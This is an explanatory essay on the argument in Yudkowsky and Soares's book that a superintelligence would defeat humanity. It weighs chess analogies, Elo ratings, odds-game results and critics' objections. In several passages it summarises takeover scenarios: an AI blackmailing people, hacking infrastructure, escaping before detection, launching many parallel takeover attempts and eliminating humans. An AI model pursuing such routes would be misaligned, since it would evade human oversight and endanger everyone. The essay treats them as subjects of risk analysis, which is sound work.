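# Predicting that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without predicting how: the argument in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

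## What do Yudkowsky and Soares say would happen in a conflict with a superintelligence?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks every human being. They expect that if any group anywhere builds such an AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for about two decades, and Soares is its president. The book, which Little, Brown published in September 2025, is short (about 60,000 words, by Soares's count in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*) and written for a general audience. Each chapter ends with a code that links to a website where Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections at greater length, though they say in *Resources for Introduction* that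 the book covers the entire core argument by itself.

The book's thesis depends on the prediction that humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence that pursued something people could not live with. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the contest would not be close, and that anyone can foresee the outcome without knowing what the machine would do. Some readers who agree that AI could be very dangerous stop agreeing here, because Yudkowsky and Soares predict a result but decline to predict the events leading up to it.

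By superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares mean an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", as quoted in Jakub Kraus's Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Chapter 1 of the book defines it more formally as a mind much more capable than any human at nearly every problem of "steering and prediction", a definition reproduced in a LessWrong reader's review, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, Another Semi-Outsider Review*. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, gives the stock market as an example of a narrow predictor and the chess program Stockfish as an example of a narrow steerer. Neither has much in common with a brain, but this definition counts anything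 that does the work of predicting and steering as intelligent.

This compares the machine with each human individually. In a war against humanity, it would face eight billion people with their armies and laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares make that comparison too, and Kraus quotes them on an advanced stage "smarter than humanity collectively". People in the field use the term "superintelligence" loosely. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that he doesn't think there is one standard definition. He defines it as an AI better at every cognitive task than any human, and likely better than all humans combined. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between outperforming any one human and outperforming all humans combined.

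A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with human interests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that greater intelligence would not fix this. Excellent predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but becoming better at steering events does not lead opponents to want the same outcome, as with two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war.

The last pair of terms comes from the book's introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". An easy call is a prediction one can make with confidence, usually about where things end up. A hard call is one that nobody can make reliably, such as when it will happen or by what path. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions. When he wrote to warn the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have said that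 the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive for the same reason. They also point to the record of people who try. Between 2021 and 2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their estimate for "truly general AI" from 2049 to 2033.

Szilard is a good example for timing but a weaker one for the outcome of a conflict, because he knew the mechanism that would make a bomb work. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how a superintelligence would win, but they still class its victory as an easy call. They argue that anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict its moves.

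### Where the fight comes in the book

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in chapter 6, "We'd Lose", the last chapter in the first of the book's three parts. In chapters 1 to 5, they describe the adversary. They argue that machines can become smarter than people. Engineers grow modern AIs through an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, so they cannot tell from the numbers how a system will behave. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue success with some persistence, which is all Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that an AI "wants" something. The resulting goals may differ from the ones the trainers intended.

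Yudkowsky and Soares support that last step with an analogy to evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example that natural selection favoured humans who sought energy-rich food, but humans came to like sweetness and invented sucralose, which has no energy. The argument also doesn't require the AI to hate anyone, since people clear orangutans' forests even though most bear orangutans no ill will.

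By chapter 6, Yudkowsky and Soares take the conflict for granted and ask who would win. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the questions the chapter covers, including how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. According to AI Frontiers' summary, they answer the first question by saying that an AI could pay or blackmail people, break into the systems that run infrastructure and eventually take control of robots. They cite a real language model with an account on X that asked for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This case is evidence that a program can collect money from people who are happy to give it, but not that it could take things from people who are fighting back.

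Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity would lose. Kraus quotes their comparison of the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, and lists their reasons. A superintelligence could use science that humans haven't discovered. It might think thousands of times faster than a person, because transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and it could copy itself in minutes. The second part of the book tells a story in which a fictional AI named Sable wins.

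### The argument as premises

The argument of chapter 6 comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence is better than humanity at steering events towards its goals.
2. Its goals conflict with ours.
3. When two sides steer towards incompatible outcomes, the better steerer wins, even if observers cannot foresee its moves.
4. Nothing in the physical or political world cancels the advantage.

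Therefore humanity would lose.

If "better at steering" just means "gets its way against opposition", the argument is circular, because premise 1 already contains the conclusion. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes roughly this objection, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling the conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The objection holds only if they never argue that mental ability leads to control over events, and they do argue for that. Still, it shows that premise 1 is informative only if it means that superiority at mental tasks would turn into superiority at getting things done in a world full of opponents.

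Timothy B. Lee denies that intelligence would give an AI as much power as the argument requires. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that living organisms, battles and elections are too complex for any mind, however clever, to fully understand or control. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say in the book's early chapters that nobody can predict some products of evolution and AI training in detail, and he sees no reason why a superintelligence designing organisms should be exempt.

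Premise 2 is the alignment problem, which chapter 6 carries over from earlier chapters. It matters again when people propose using other AIs to defend themselves, since those AIs would have to be on humanity's side.

Premise 3 uses the chess comparison. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* states the principle that the smarter an AI is, the harder its individual actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. Lee answers that chess is a poor model because both players see the whole board, the rules are simple and the two sides start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than any government. He adds that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War but neither gained much power, while Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, whom he considers less intelligent, kept control throughout.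 The gap in ability between Turing and Churchill is tiny compared with the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so the example doesn't settle the question, but it does show that premise 3 holds only when other things are equal.

Most of the practical objections are to premise 4, which amounts to the claim that other things are equal enough. Experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Computers need electricity and spare parts, which people currently provide. Rival companies might have AIs nearly as good, and somebody might switch the machine off. Five of the seven objections on the supplement's index for chapter 6 are of this practical kind. Yudkowsky and Soares give them confident one-line answers, such as that a smart AI escapes before anyone knows there is an issue and that developers won't keep it in a box.

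Premise 4 is that *nothing* cancels the AI's advantage, so a single obstacle that holds would be enough to refute it. MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's own statement of its case, argues that the AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work, which means that defenders would have to stop them all. Both points are correct, so the objections that threaten the argument are the ones about obstacles to many routes at once. Better security at biology laboratories, which Kraus recommends, would close one route and leave the others open. A need for slow experiments, if it is real and unavoidable, would hold up every route that depends on new technology.

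### Winning, winning quickly, and killing everyone

The conclusion above is that humanity would lose. The book's title says that everyone would die, and the surrounding discussion often adds "soon". The evidence for these three claims differs.

Yudkowsky and Soares's first prediction is that the AI would end up holding power. Along the way, it would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

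The second is that this would happen fast. MIRI expects a superintelligence to gain such an advantage "very quickly", and suggests picturing it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would give that nation a little over 190 years of thinking. MIRI concedes that research also requires testing, which would be a bottleneck and limit the gain from faster thinking. Many copies of a superintelligence could also run at once. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They expect a superintelligence to use human factories and laboratories until it has built better ones.

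A takeover does not have to be fast to succeed. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the plague that Sable releases goes on for years. But a slow takeover gives people time to notice and competitors time to catch up, so doubts about speed are also reasons to think the AI is less likely to win.

The third claim, that everyone would die, depends on what the AI does after it wins. MIRI describes three routes from takeover to extinction. The AI might use up the air, water and sunlight that people need. It might remove humans because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or its expanding industry might give off so much heat and waste that the planet became uninhabitable, possibly within months. Soares put the general idea more mildly on Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI answers the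 suggestion that an AI would keep people as trading partners by saying that humans did not go on trading with horses once they had cars.

Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this picture but reaches a different conclusion. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he supposes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and asks how many people then die. He guesses that there is about a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction, and that around half of all living people die in expectation. His extinction estimate isn't higher mainly because keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have such a motive, either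 because they care a little or because some other party offers them something in return, and about 20 per cent likely that the motive would fail to help, which leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that it exists and suffices. Takeover itself might still kill a great many people, since violence may make it easier.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the figures are his guesses. The distinction between defeat and extinction doesn't depend on them. Someone can be certain that humanity would lose and still doubt that it would die out, and an argument against extinction doesn't refute the claim that humanity would lose.

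### How reviewers took it

Some people who praise the book don't accept its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, writes on the publisher's page that he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction, but admits this may be a failure of imagination on his part. Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, calls the first two parts the best explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience. He was not persuaded of the thesis, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares left crucial counterarguments unanswered.

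Lee divides the book's case into three steps: people will build superhuman AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. He calls the second step the weakest link. He says this is an unusual objection, since many people in the AI industry accept that superintelligence would be powerful and argue about whether they can align it. Lee agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that engineers cannot make such systems reliably follow human instructions, but he doesn't think the systems could defeat humanity.

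Kraus considers the outcome of a conflict one of three questions the book leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives. He writes that intelligence is not the same as power, and that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might be hard even for a superhuman AI, especially one that is only moderately superhuman. He disagrees with the book most about these weaker AIs. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself at will, think faster than people and work around the clock.

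## How can anyone know who will win without knowing the moves?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but they consider predicting how it would do so a hard one. They use a comparison with the chess engine Stockfish to show that these judgements are compatible. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that only someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish 17 could predict its moves. Quirk quotes both judgements in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* and thinks chapter 6 is strong.

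Anyone who plays chess worse than Stockfish must fail to predict at least some of its moves. If they could always predict what Stockfish would play, they could play that move at each turn of their own games and be exactly as strong as Stockfish. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out much of his later thinking, concludes that people who write a program that plays better than they do give up the ability to predict, unaided, exactly what it will play.

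People can still predict some of the moves. A beginner can tell that Stockfish will usually recapture when its queen is taken. Quirk found a similar prediction among the book's easy calls, set in 1975, that future chess AIs will not throw their queens away. But one bad move in forty can lose a game, so predicting most of the moves is not enough to play like the engine.

A reader of Arbital raised a different doubt, suggesting that a patient person could predict a chess program's every move by working through all its calculations on paper. This is possible in theory, though the reader admitted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. But that person would be running the program by hand, and the principle concerns what people can predict without doing that, in the time they have.

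### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky made the comparison long before the book. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asked what he believed when he believed that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was a highly intelligent chess player. He was too weak at chess to tell Kasparov's moves from those of "Mr. G", an imaginary grandmaster not in the running for world champion. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. He worried that his belief about Kasparov might just be disguised ignorance, because it made no difference to any move he expected.

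He answered that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects the final position to be one that counts as a win for Kasparov. That class of positions is enormous and vague, but it also excludes an enormous number of positions, and a game that ended in one of those would be evidence against his belief. The better he thinks Kasparov is compared with Mr. G, the more probability he puts on Kasparov winning rather than drawing or losing.

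In the essay's other example, which has no opponent, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because people usually predict an outcome, such as the future positions of the planets, by modelling the present and running the model forward. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts at heads and turns over every minute, anyone can see that it will show heads after a hundred minutes. But the same shortcut also gives the answer for minute 37, whereas Yudkowsky can predict his friend's destination without being able to predict the turns.

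He says he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He describes knowing the city as a relation between the friend and the city, which seems right, because an excellent driver who arrived in town yesterday might well get lost. He doesn't mention that the airport must be reachable in the time available, presumably because it is too obvious that even the best driver can't cover forty miles in ten minutes. Many of the practical objections to the book amount to saying that a superintelligence might also face limits that no amount of skill can overcome.

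### Vingean uncertainty

This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces a passage in which Vinge recalls trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. Vinge came to think that the problem went beyond fiction. He wrote that once intelligences greater than ours exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding.

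Yudkowsky keeps only part of this and is much more optimistic than Vinge was about what people can foresee. In his version, Vingean uncertainty means becoming less confident about what a smarter agent will do and more confident about the outcome. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

You can be confident about who will win a game without being confident about the moves. Arbital illustrates this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and at every turn you write down a probability for each move it might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. Your predictions about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

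A surprising move also means something different depending on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it found something you missed and that you are in more trouble than you knew. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that its random draw produced a blunder.

In a simpler example, a bystander watches the owner of a four-digit combination lock open it. The bystander doesn't know the code, so they may give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance of being dialled next. A machine that dialled digits at random with those odds would open the lock once in 10,000 tries, but the bystander rightly expects the owner to open it straight away. The odds reflect the bystander's ignorance of the code rather than any randomness in what the owner dials.

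All this applies only where there is room to play better than people do. Arbital notes that the unpredictability may disappear in a very simple, closed domain, because people may already know the best possible play. This is true of noughts and crosses and of the very end of a chess game. Computers have produced tables of perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and someone using them would do at least as well as any superintelligence. The mostly sympathetic *Book Review* quotes the book's definition of superintelligence, which allows for this by covering problems "where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". The definition can't settle whether a conflict with humanity is a problem of that kind, because that depends on facts about the world.

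### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players have a number for how much better one player is than another. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win scores 1, a draw scores half and a loss scores 0. For equal players D is zero and E is a half. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten becomes one tenth, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, about 0.99, and 1,200 points gives 1/1.001, about 0.999. Each extra 400 points multiplies by ten the ratio between the stronger player's expected score and the weaker player's.

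The formula uses only the two players' ratings, not their openings, style or moves. The ratings come from earlier results, rising when a player scores more than the formula predicted and falling when the player scores less. This makes the belief about Kasparov easy to test. His rating peaked at 2,851. If Mr. G is rated 2,500, the rating a player must reach to become a grandmaster, Kasparov should score about 88 points in a hundred games. If they each scored 50, the belief would be wrong.

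*The Future of AI* (2026), an online report on computer chess, puts Stockfish's rating above 3,700. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Across a gap of 818 points, Carlsen at his best would have an expected score of about 0.009 per game. If he never won, he would draw about one game in 56.

These figures are less certain than they look, because the two ratings come from separate lists. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would leave all its predictions unchanged. Each list's starting point is therefore a convention, and two lists share a scale only if players on one regularly play those on the other. Stockfish gets its rating from games against other programs, on particular hardware and at particular time limits, while Carlsen got his against people. Top players rarely play serious games against top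 engines any more, so there are few results for aligning the lists. Even if the engine list ran 300 points too high, though, Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen would still be about 0.95.

Predictions from ratings also become unreliable at very large gaps. An ordinary player rated 1,100 is 2,600 points behind Stockfish, which gives the player an expected score of about one in three million. Nobody could play enough games to check that, and in practice it is surely too low, because computers crash or lose power more often than that. Beyond some point, making the stronger side even stronger hardly changes how confident anyone should be that it will win, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether something outside the game will decide the result.

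Yudkowsky and Soares accept that easy calls can be wrong. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found that one example was the prediction that Vesna Vulović would die in a 1972 plane crash. She survived, and they cite her case in the final chapter as a reason for hope.

### What the prediction rests on

People are confident that Stockfish will win its next game against a human because they know it plays to win, they have measured how often it won past games, and the next game will have the same rules as those games.

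The known goal is the easiest of these to take for granted. The post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that many different goals look like trying to win when the only options are legal chess moves, but that few of them would look like trying to win in the real world. This doesn't affect predictions about chess, but it does mean that Stockfish's goal doesn't extend beyond the game. Someone who is losing to it can switch off the computer, and it will do nothing to stop them. A commenter replied that the worry concerns AIs whose training isn't confined to one narrow domain. That is a fair answer, but the evidence that such an AI would have goals in the wider world then has to come from the book's earlier chapters, because the chess comparison provides none.

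A bigger difference between the two cases is how much we know about the player's goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. But the book says the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict", as quoted in *Book Review*. So nobody can say where a superintelligence would steer the world as confidently as anyone can say that Stockfish is aiming for checkmate.

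Arbital suggests a partial way round this. Someone who found a huge alien machine might recognise superconducting cables as a good way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, one might expect an AI to seek energy and avoid interference whatever its final goal. From that expectation and the premise that its goals conflict with ours, one can predict that people would fail to stop it. This is a weaker prediction than chess allows, but it is enough for the claim that humanity would lose.

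A player's record can justify predicting that it will win even if its play is imperfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which Stockfish recommended a line that led only to a draw, because it overvalued extra material that could not help it win. Stockfish still beats humans easily. An AI with some glaring weaknesses could be just as predictable a winner, provided its opponents couldn't steer the contest towards those weaknesses.

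But records go out of date. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996 by four points to two, as a comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out. Anyone who predicted from that score that he would win the 1997 rematch was wrong, because IBM had improved the program in the meantime. Humanity's excellent record against every other species on Earth may be a similarly poor guide to how it would do against a new kind of opponent.

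### Pinballs and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* were unimpressed. One objected that the same reasoning would make gravity intelligent, since everyone knows a pinball will end up in the hole even though its path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate.

The reader is right that a predictable ending is no sign of intelligence, but others in the thread found a difference between the ball and Kasparov. If you knew the odds of every bounce, you could work out from those alone that the ball ends up in the hole. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he wins, for the same reason that RandomBlue loses. You would also need to know that he is trying to win. If the hole is blocked, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a road closed takes another one. As one reader pointed out, water never climbs a small rise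 to reach a longer drop on the other side.

This matters for the book because its introduction, in a passage Quirk quotes, explains easy calls with examples of the pinball kind. The examples are that your lottery ticket won't win and that an ice cube in hot water will melt, although no one can trace the molecules. Both predictions come from counting, since nearly all tickets lose and nearly all the paths the molecules could take end with the ice melted. Stockfish's victory is the opposite case, because nearly all the sequences of moves open to it would lose to a competent human, and it wins by finding ones that don't. We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose even if it was filled in at random, but predicting that Stockfish will win takes positive evidence of skill, because random moves would lose.

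Quirk objects that the physics analogy hints at the certainty of a natural law. He calls this a quibble, but I think it is more serious than that for the question of who would win.

The analogy better fits the book's separate claim that very few of the goals an AI might end up with would leave room for thriving humans, because that claim depends on counting possible goals.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky was treating something ordinary as mysterious. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, the room will stay at about 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. In all control systems, the actions are unpredictable because they respond to unpredictable circumstances, and those responses keep the result predictable. On this view, the driver and Kasparov are further examples.

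The thermostat example helps the book's case because it makes predicting a result without knowing the actions look routine. But that prediction depends on knowing how a thermostat works, which also lets an engineer say when it will fail, for instance on a night too cold for the boiler. Nobody understands Kasparov that well. According to the reader, people rely instead on his track record, which shows that he can beat ordinary masters and so lets us predict that he will.

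### Predicting without a track record

Chess players are called stronger because of their past results. No superintelligence has ever existed, so none has a track record, and Yudkowsky and Soares instead predict the results from their definition of superintelligence. If an AI had the equivalent of a 1,200-point lead over humanity at getting its way, humanity would almost certainly lose. But nobody has measured a rating for that contest, and the evidence that a real AI would have such a lead must come from somewhere else.

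In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares argues that chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, yet humans have walked on the Moon while chimpanzees don't even write bad scientific papers. Humans started out naked on the savannah, with no equipment, and ended up with computer chip factories. This is a real case of greater intelligence turning into power, but it is only one case, and it unfolded over a very long time against species that could not organise a defence.

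Soares also imagines someone watching early primates bang rocks together and predicting nuclear reactors within a couple of million years. Other observers, he says, could have replied that evolution works far too slowly, and the truth would have been hard to see without knowing what to look for. He uses this to warn against assuming that AI will take a long time. But it also suggests that the best precedent for the book's easy call would have been hard to predict.

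The book's second precedent is meetings between societies with different technology, and Quirk quotes its example of the Aztecs facing guns. History contains many such meetings, so this precedent has a longer record than the first. But the Spaniards were not a more intelligent species than the Aztecs, so these cases are evidence only that better technology tends to win. The argument still needs support for the claim that greater intelligence would produce that technology.

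This style of forecasting can also be judged by its track record. The easy calls in Quirk's list include a 2006 prediction that a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold in carefully chosen cases. Many people thought that was crazy, according to *Book Review*, and then Google's AI laboratory DeepMind solved much more of the problem without a superintelligence. The prediction was good, and if anything too cautious. But it was about whether a mind could solve a scientific problem with nobody working against it. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose the examples themselves, which makes it hard to know how many similar predictions have failed.

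Yudkowsky and Soares are wary of extrapolating from an AI's safety record. Kraus quotes their warning that an AI people can safely test is operating "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. The same concern applies, though less strongly, to using an AI's record of ability to predict who would win. A more capable system usually keeps its predecessors' abilities, while its behaviour may change once it has new options, so a record of ability should carry forward better than a record of good conduct. But the record of ability covers only the tasks people have measured, which do not include defeating humanity.

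People sometimes confidently predict who would win a contest that has never taken place. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without any human games and decisively beat Stockfish in 2017 after less than 24 hours of training. The essay describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together against AlphaZero, with a day for each move. The writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, and most chess players would probably expect the same result.

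It is safe to predict that one chess machine would beat everybody at once, because the match would be so much like real ones. The board and the rules would be the same, and grandmasters who consulted each other would still be choosing one move at a time. Outside chess, people gain far more by working together. No individual could build an aircraft carrier or run a vaccine programme, so an AI's lead over each person separately is a much poorer guide to its lead over all of them.

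## Is the real world enough like chess for the prediction to carry over?

Lee objects to the chess comparison partly because in chess both players see the whole board and start with equal forces. In his Understanding AI review, he also notes that the rules are simple enough for engines to look many moves ahead. One of his readers added that chess players know all the rules in advance, that the game has a definite end, and that it is fairly easy to tell who is ahead at any point. A conflict between a superintelligence and humanity would have none of these features.

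Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make a broader version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI to earlier technologies such as electricity. They think games mislead people about what AI could do elsewhere, because being faster than an opponent rarely matters as much outside a game. Narayanan's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess", and his slides on the essay suggest another reason for this. Human chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, and computers can calculate more, but medical researchers need knowledge that nobody has, and calculating faster doesn't by itself supply it.

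Programmers have built strong AIs for games that lack some of chess's features, so there is evidence about which features matter.

### Hidden information

Complete information probably matters least. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. It used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself a vast number of times, calculates how much better its other options would have done, and shifts towards the best of them. Its average play gradually approaches an equilibrium, which in a two-player game is a strategy no opponent can beat in the long run. Such a strategy includes bluffing at random, just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by always calling or always folding.

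Other methods work in larger games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. Its tree of possible games is 10^175 times larger than that of Go. DeepMind's Stratego program reached the top three on a major online platform in 2022. Another DeepMind program had already reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which players must send out scouts to learn what their opponent is building.

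Hidden information is a problem for both sides. One reader replied to Lee on Understanding AI that an AI with far from perfect predictions could still wipe out humanity, because it would only need to be much better than people.

Hidden cards and luck make some outcomes harder to predict. Suppose the better of two players has a 55 per cent chance of winning each hand. Over 1,001 hands, that player will win the majority more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but still has a 45 per cent chance of losing any single hand. If a conflict with a superintelligence came down to one or two big gambles, the outcome would be much harder to predict than a chess game, even if the AI was clearly the better player. Predicting that the AI would win is safer if it can spread its effort over many small steps and recover from the ones that fail.

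Poker players also know what is in the deck, so they can list every hand an opponent might hold and work out the odds of each. Nobody could list everything a government might be hiding or every way a new weapon might fail.

### Rules that the players have to discover

A chess program can calculate exactly how a knight move will change the board, so it can look twenty moves ahead without its picture of the position becoming less accurate. Real-world predictions become less accurate with each step. If each step of a twenty-step plan has a 95 per cent chance of going as predicted, the whole plan has only a 36 per cent chance. A planner can change course, but only after each surprise has happened. Lee concludes that progress often depends less on brainpower than on the time and resources needed to gain experience.

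But not knowing the rules might help the more intelligent side. If two people have to work out a game's rules as they play, the one who learns more from each move will soon be playing much better than the other. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that intelligence lets you learn more from each experiment and run faster, more informative ones.

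DeepMind's program MuZero gives this reply some support. It learned from experience what its moves would lead to, because its programmers did not build the rules of chess or Go into the model it uses to look ahead. It still became about as strong as AlphaZero, which did have the rules. But MuZero learned from an enormous number of practice games, which it could lose without consequence. An AI could practise some of the skills it would need in a conflict with humanity, such as writing software or persuading people, but not the whole conflict, and a failed first attempt would probably make people much more careful.

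MuZero's practice games also had clear results, so it could learn what worked. Wars and political struggles often have no agreed end, and historians can still disagree a century later about what decided them. This would make it harder for an AI to learn from its successes and failures, and harder for people to notice that they were losing.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at forecasting or persuasion than people using AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that their predictions about these two skills have already failed or soon will, and suggests that their argument may age as it would have in chess. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a good player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Forecasting and persuasion, unlike chess, have no fixed rules and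 no perfect simulator. If people stop adding anything there too, this difference will look like a weaker protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

### Starting with fewer pieces

Lee thinks even a small difference in intelligence can decide a chess game because both sides start with equal forces. Chess players can test how much this matters by playing odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

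Leela Chess Zero is a free engine in the same class as Stockfish. Volunteers have made versions of it that specialise in odds games, and these had played more than a million games against people on the website Lichess by December 2025. Most of those games were fast and informal, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test. The players met at a chess club and competed for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The engine played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to twelve games at once.

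The table compares the Jerusalem result with the engine's record at rook odds in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The last row, from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), is for a contest in which the engine started without its queen and its opponent without one knight.

| Engine's handicap | Human's time | Human opponents | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
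| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, blitz rating over 2700 | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

Even very strong chess players have misjudged how much extra material would help them against an engine. For decades, people assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any engine. In 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, had that advantage in a 14-game match against the engine Leela and lost by 9.5 to 4.5. He had already lost to Leela with an extra knight, and according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

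In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, beat the engine at rook odds, and some players who scored above 90 lost. The engine kept positions complicated until its opponent overlooked something. This is some evidence against Lee's objection, because it shows that a large enough advantage in skill can make up for a large material deficit.

The engine learned to do this by training against weak opponents. A normal engine looks for the move that works best against perfect replies, which helps little when perfect replies would beat every move. The volunteers first added a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Then they trained neural networks for particular handicaps, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that these were much stronger. A discussion in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*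 adds that the training opponents were Maia networks, which imitate human play. An AI facing humanity would similarly need to know what mistakes people make. It would have a huge amount of writing about people to learn from, but no practice at beating them comparable to the engine's.

The results also depend heavily on how much time the players have. A performance rating is the rating at which Elo's formula would predict a player's actual results. At rook odds, the engine's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters but only 2321 in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero attributes the difference of about 600 points to how much better people play when they have longer to think. By Elo's formula, 600 points changes the ratio between the two sides' expected scores by a factor of about 32. An AI that forced people to decide quickly would have a much larger advantage than one that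 had to give them time to think.

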